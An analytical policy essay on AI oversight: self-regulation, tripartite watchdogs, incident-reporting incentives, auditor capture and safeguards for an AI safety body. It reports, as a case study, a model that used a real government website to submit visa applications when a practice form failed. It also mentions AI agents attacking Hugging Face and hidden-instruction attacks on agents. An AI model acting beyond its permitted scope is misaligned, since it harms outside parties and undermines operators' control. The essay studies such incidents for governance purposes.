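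Some companies may also want a federal law, because it would bind their rivals and might cost less to comply with than several state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements it to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Officials could not pressure a company that wants a federal law by threatening to pass one, so they would need other leverage.

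### The shadow of hierarchy

European industries have made more demanding promises when a law was a real possibility. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that the prospect of European legislation was an important reason why the plastics and paper industries began to regulate themselves.

In 2000 the European Commission published a paper on the environmental problems of PVC, a common plastic, and discussed possible legislation. The PVC industry launched a ten-year programme, Vinyl 2010, and promised to recycle an extra 200,000 tonnes of used PVC a year by 2010. It recycled about 260,000 tonnes that year. The paper industry promised in 2000 that by 2005 Europe would recycle 56 per cent of the paper it used.

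These promises differ from the Accord in two ways that matter for enforcement. Anyone with the figures can count tonnes of plastic, so the Commission would have known if the industry had fallen short, but there is no agreed measure of how well a company controls its models. The Commission also proposes European laws, and it already had a subject for one. The White House, by contrast, is following up the Accord while telling the companies that it doesn't want a law.

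The political scientists Tanja Börzel and Thomas Risse have pointed out a dilemma in relying on the threat of legislation. A government that lacks expertise and staff needs companies' help the most, but companies have little reason to fear a law that it could neither write nor enforce. The US testing centre's small budget therefore weakens the government's position before negotiations begin. More money for the centre would make the threat more credible, even if Congress never passed a law.

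The threat also works only if someone notices when a company breaks its promise. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the firm meets the standard it accepts, but in practice a company that expects nobody to check can accept an expensive standard and spend very little on meeting it.

### A third party at the table

The conditions that help a regulator cooperate with a company also help the company capture it. An inspector who has some discretion and visits the same factory for years can forgive honest mistakes, which gives the manager a reason to admit them. But the inspector may also grow too close to the manager and start forgiving everything. Moving inspectors around or taking away their discretion would make both capture and cooperation harder.

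Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which they called tripartism. The state would give a public interest group three rights:

- to see all the information that the regulator has;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

They argued that this makes capture more expensive. Suppose a company gains 20 from a lenient regulator and can win the regulator over at a cost of 12. With a public interest group at the table, it must win over the group as well. If that costs 6, the total is 18, and capture still pays. But Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted groups to compete for the seat, so that a rival could replace one that had gone soft. If the company then had to win over the rival for another 6, the total would be 24 and capture would no longer pay. (These numbers are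 invented.)

The arrangement could also protect an honest regulator from threats. If a consumer group already has a finding, the testing unit cannot suppress it, so a developer gains nothing by threatening to withhold its next model. The group would also be a witness if an official in the same meeting hinted that an export licence depended on a company's silence.

The third party can be captured too. A company can give it money, hire its staff or flatter its leaders with early access to new models. Competition for the seat helps only if outsiders can tell when the group has become too lenient, which they can't do when testing is classified. Independence is a particular problem in AI because many safety groups rely on a few large donors, some of whom have invested in AI companies.

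A third party can also be too hostile for cooperation to work. If it sues over every mistake a company admits, the company will stop admitting mistakes. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that a zealous group could block a deal that would leave the public better off. Their arrangement works best when the group goes after companies that cheat, but not those that report a problem and fix it.

In AI, full tripartism would mean showing an outside group how a model helps people attack a power grid. The members would need security clearances, which the government could refuse or withdraw, giving it leverage over its own watchdog. A more limited version seems feasible. The group could see all unclassified results and a list of the classified tests, without their contents. If it suspected that officials had hidden something, it could ask an inspector general with the right clearance to investigate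 and report to Congress. This would catch less than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted, but it would improve on the Super Intelligence Force's promise of outreach.

### A warning and an offer of relief

The Force has sent mixed signals about what happens to companies that report incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when this failed to load, it found and used the real form on a government website. None of the applications went through, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

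The Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Stan quotes its leaders' warning that delayed notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". They did not say what the penalty would be. The warning was reasonable in itself, but its timing was unfortunate because a company had just reported itself. A developer with a similar undisclosed incident might have concluded that it was safer not to report it.

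The tone changed at a White House meeting on 12 November, when the Force urged government agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next twelve months, possibly longer. This account comes from Shorouk News, an Egyptian newspaper that relayed a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. The official said agencies' criteria for acting after an incident might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing information.

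Accounts differ on who would benefit. Shorouk News reported that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA, relying on an administration statement, described two separate plans. Providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, while AI developers would get national standards for reporting safety incidents. Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the task force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

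The relief was therefore probably meant for the victims of attacks, and CNA and Geller agree on this. Even the official in the Bloomberg report was describing how regulators respond to cyber incidents, and regulators normally look at the organisation that was hacked. An AI company could benefit if it were attacked, but none of the accounts clearly describes relief for a developer whose own agent carries out an attack, so October's warning apparently still applies to that developer.

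Such a developer may not need much relief. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may not make clear whether AI companies are liable for their agents' hacks. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly covers intentional access, so a developer can argue that it never intended its agent to leave the test environment.

The Force can only urge agencies to hold back. It cannot stop a state attorney general from suing, as California's did in November.

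### When a safe harbour brings in more reports

A company that has had an incident compares the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of staying silent. Suppose a report would bring fines and damages of 50. If the company stays silent, it has a 30 per cent chance of being found out, and would then owe the same 50 plus 20 for hiding the incident. Silence costs 0.3 × 70 = 21 on average, which is less than 50, so the company does not report.

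The company would report if a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to 15. It would also report, without any relief, if the penalty for concealment were much larger. Raising that penalty from 20 to 120 would bring the expected cost of silence to 0.3 × 170 = 51. Legislators can also combine the two measures, offering less relief when the penalty is harsher.

The relief is wasted on incidents that would come out anyway. If the chance of discovery were 90 per cent, staying silent would cost the company 63, so it would report even at the full cost of 50. A safe harbour would then save the company 35, and the government would learn nothing extra. Relief is most useful for near misses inside a laboratory, which outsiders rarely discover, and of little use for public incidents such as a citywide power cut.

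The same relief from liability can make companies careless. Suppose a precaution costs 10 a year and cuts the chance of an incident from 40 to 10 per cent. At a liability of 50, it saves the company 15 on average and is worth buying. If the company reports every incident and reporting cuts the liability to 15, the precaution saves only 4.5 and the company won't buy it. The government would then receive more reports partly because there were more incidents. Damage to its own systems and reputation would still give the company some reason to be careful, but a developer may bear little of the damage that its agent does to others.

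The Force's argument is strongest for a hospital or bank that had reasonable defences until AI made attacks much easier. But in negligence cases, courts already judge defences by what was reasonable at the time, so relief would most help companies whose defences were not reasonable. Regulators, however, may be working from outdated checklists, and even a careful company has to pay lawyers to prove that it was careful. These problems justify updating the checklists, and perhaps delaying fines while agencies do so, but they are a weak reason to stop enforcement for every company attacked with AI.

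In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, EPIC, a privacy group, objects more broadly to a Senate bill on telecommunications security that would limit both technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. It calls the bill dangerous at a time when AI systems are finding software weaknesses much faster than before. On the other side, FDD (2026), a national security think tank, argues that companies will hesitate to share newly found vulnerabilities with the Gold Eagle programme if doing so creates liability or antitrust problems.

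Both can be right if the law protects the report from use as evidence but leaves liability for the incident unchanged. A victim could still sue, but would need other evidence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works roughly like this. It protects companies from liability for monitoring their networks and sharing information about threats, but not for the weak defences that let an attacker in. CNA reported in November that the Act was due to expire the following month.

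A draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would strictly limit the use of certain information that companies would submit to the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission. Officials could use it for only one purpose and would have to withhold it from the public "without discretion". These limits would reassure a company that fears the Pentagon might read its reports, but they would also prevent officials from using the reports to warn the public. A better version would allow summaries that don't identify the company.

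A duty to report makes it less important to persuade companies to cooperate. A federal rule due in early 2027 will require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The duty falls on the company that experiences the incident, so if an AI agent breaks into a bank, the bank will have to report it but the agent's developer probably won't.

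OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office, as well as the public, about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. American state laws may be less suited to such events. Under California's SB 53, for example, losing control of a model is a reportable incident in itself only if someone dies or is injured. It isn't clear that the European law prompted OpenAI's report, since the company also made the attack public.

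Any duty or safe harbour needs a definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that, four years after Congress passed the 2022 law behind the 72-hour rule, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. For AI, the testing centre, the NSA and CISA offered definitions in voluntary guidance on 16 October. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or security, and an event that came close is a near miss. But if an outsider tricks the agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies treat the action as instructed. A developer that has to report only control incidents could therefore leave out such an attack, even though other developers would want to know about it.

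### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, even though those auditors could find problems the companies would rather not report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when this arrangement changes. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions.

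The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of an honest audit.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
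4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors made them up. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The more accurate audits also led plants to cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

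Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment cannot show how much each one mattered. Random assignment might do little if auditors never expected anyone to check their work. The regulator could also close the plants, which gave them a reason to respond to an honest report.

The Accord resembles the old system in Gujarat, because each company picks its own auditor and can choose a different one the next year. AI auditors may have more to lose than Gujarat's did, because a large accounting or security firm has a reputation to protect. The Gujarat auditors also sold cheap, routine work in a market where honest ones struggled to compete. But a second measurement can easily expose a falsified soot reading, whereas nobody is due to repeat the AI auditors' tests.

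The companies could copy the new system without waiting for a law. If each of the six signatories paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the fund would receive $30 million a year, three times the testing centre's budget. The Force could draw up a list of qualified auditors and assign them at random, leaving out any with recent business ties to the company being audited. The testing centre could then repeat a fifth of each auditor's tests, or 40 out of 200.

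Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where the soot in a chimney had a true figure and two engineers could be expected to get similar readings. Two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The centre could at least check whether the auditor ran the tests it claimed and reported all the results. Before the centre could check the auditor's conclusions, the companies would have to agree on standards that someone outside the company could apply.

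### Reform designs

Several current proposals would change who assesses models. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models under the June order. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. The agencies would keep the final decision. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff.

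Her proposal deals well with the problem of the paid auditor. But the order is voluntary, so developers could still withhold the models the centres need. The centres would also depend on the Pentagon for much of their income. A centre that hoped to renew its contract might find it awkward to give Anthropic a good report, because the Pentagon has designated the company a supply chain risk. A separate sponsor, such as the Energy Department, would reduce that problem.

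Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei and Altman both support, would work inside a developer and see far more than a tester who receives a finished model. They could watch training as it happens and notice if the company changed a test after a bad result. This would make it harder for a developer to hide things, at least while the developer allows the access.

Working inside a company also increases the risk of capture. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at large banks. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up, and one employee told him that capture set in within weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also places inspectors at power plants, but it pays their salaries and limits how long they stay at one site. AI evaluators could follow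 the same rules. If the developer pays them and can remove them, they have better access than the testing centre but are no more independent of the developer.

The industry might also set up a self-regulatory organisation, which Clayton may permit, according to Daws. Clayton knows the model from his time as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). American brokers have to join a private body called FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI body with these powers could bind companies that didn't sign the Accord, and rivals would have a reason to report one another's cheating.

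In 1994 two outside economists, using public price data, discovered that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to enforce its own rules, partly because dealers had too much influence over it. If an AI body published nothing, outside researchers would have no comparable way to discover such a failure. The body would also need a regulator above it with the SEC's powers, and none currently exists for AI.

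California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Fathom, a non-profit that backed the bill, wants a market of government-authorised verifiers. These verifiers would judge outcomes such as child safety and whether people can control a system, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. A verified company would be presumed in court to have met a heightened standard of care, though an opponent could rebut this.

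This design would give developers an incentive to submit to checks. But if they can choose among competing verifiers, they will be tempted to pick the most lenient, as plants did in Gujarat. The legal protection makes this worse, because a lenient certificate would protect a developer in court as well as a strict one until someone rebutted it. The state could keep most of the benefit by assigning verifiers to developers.

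California's AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would make it easier to see which auditors are qualified, and a developer that kept switching to auditors with complaints against them would look suspicious. The bill wouldn't change who pays the auditors. Compulsory audits, as in Illinois' SB 315, would stop a company from avoiding a strict auditor by skipping the audit, but it could still look for a lenient one if it were free to choose.

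At the federal level, Representative Lori Trahan has called for compulsory third-party audits of the largest AI companies. In remarks quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, she argued that the government cannot verify every model itself and should accredit private organisations to help. Accreditation would give the government some power over a bad auditor, since it could revoke the accreditation. But it could also revoke the accreditation of an honest auditor whose findings embarrassed the White House, so her proposal would need to give that decision to someone the president cannot easily dismiss.

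### Safeguards and their costs

None of these designs alone protects a joint safety body against capture and both kinds of leverage, so the body would need several safeguards together. A legal right to test models would reduce the fear of losing access that kept the tester silent in the earlier example. But once developers can no longer withhold their models, a captured tester becomes more useful to them. A right to publish limits what they could gain from capturing it. Publication needs money that neither a developer nor an annoyed official can cut off. A compulsory levy could provide that money, just as fees from licensed companies fund most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget.

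Fixed terms may offer less protection in the United States than they seem to, because the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies. But fixed terms would still force a president to dismiss them openly. Similarly, exit rules would let companies leave but require them to explain why.

| Safeguard | In an AI safety body | Risk it reduces | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
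| Statutory access | The law obliges developers to submit their most capable models before release | A developer withholds models to influence testers | Delays; developers may stop volunteering help that the law doesn't require |
| Right to publish | Results come out after a fixed period unless a named official gives written reasons for secrecy | Testers stay silent because of capture or threats | Some reports could help attackers; more disputes over wording |
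| Separate funding | A compulsory levy pays testers and auditors, and developers don't choose them | Auditors please their clients; officials threaten the budget | Small developers may struggle to pay; Congress loses some control over spending |
| Fixed terms of office | The director serves five years, and evaluators move between developers | Political dismissal; staff grow too close to one company | A poor director is harder to remove; evaluators lose detailed knowledge of a model |
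| Limits on use of shared information | Other departments may not use incident reports for contracts, licences or prosecutions | Officials use safety reports as leverage; companies hide near misses | Investigators must find their own evidence, and some careless companies may escape |
| Exit rules | Either side gives 90 days' notice and public reasons, and finishes tests under way | Sudden withdrawal by a company, or quiet exclusion by the government | Some companies may refuse to join; a company can still cooperate less without leaving |
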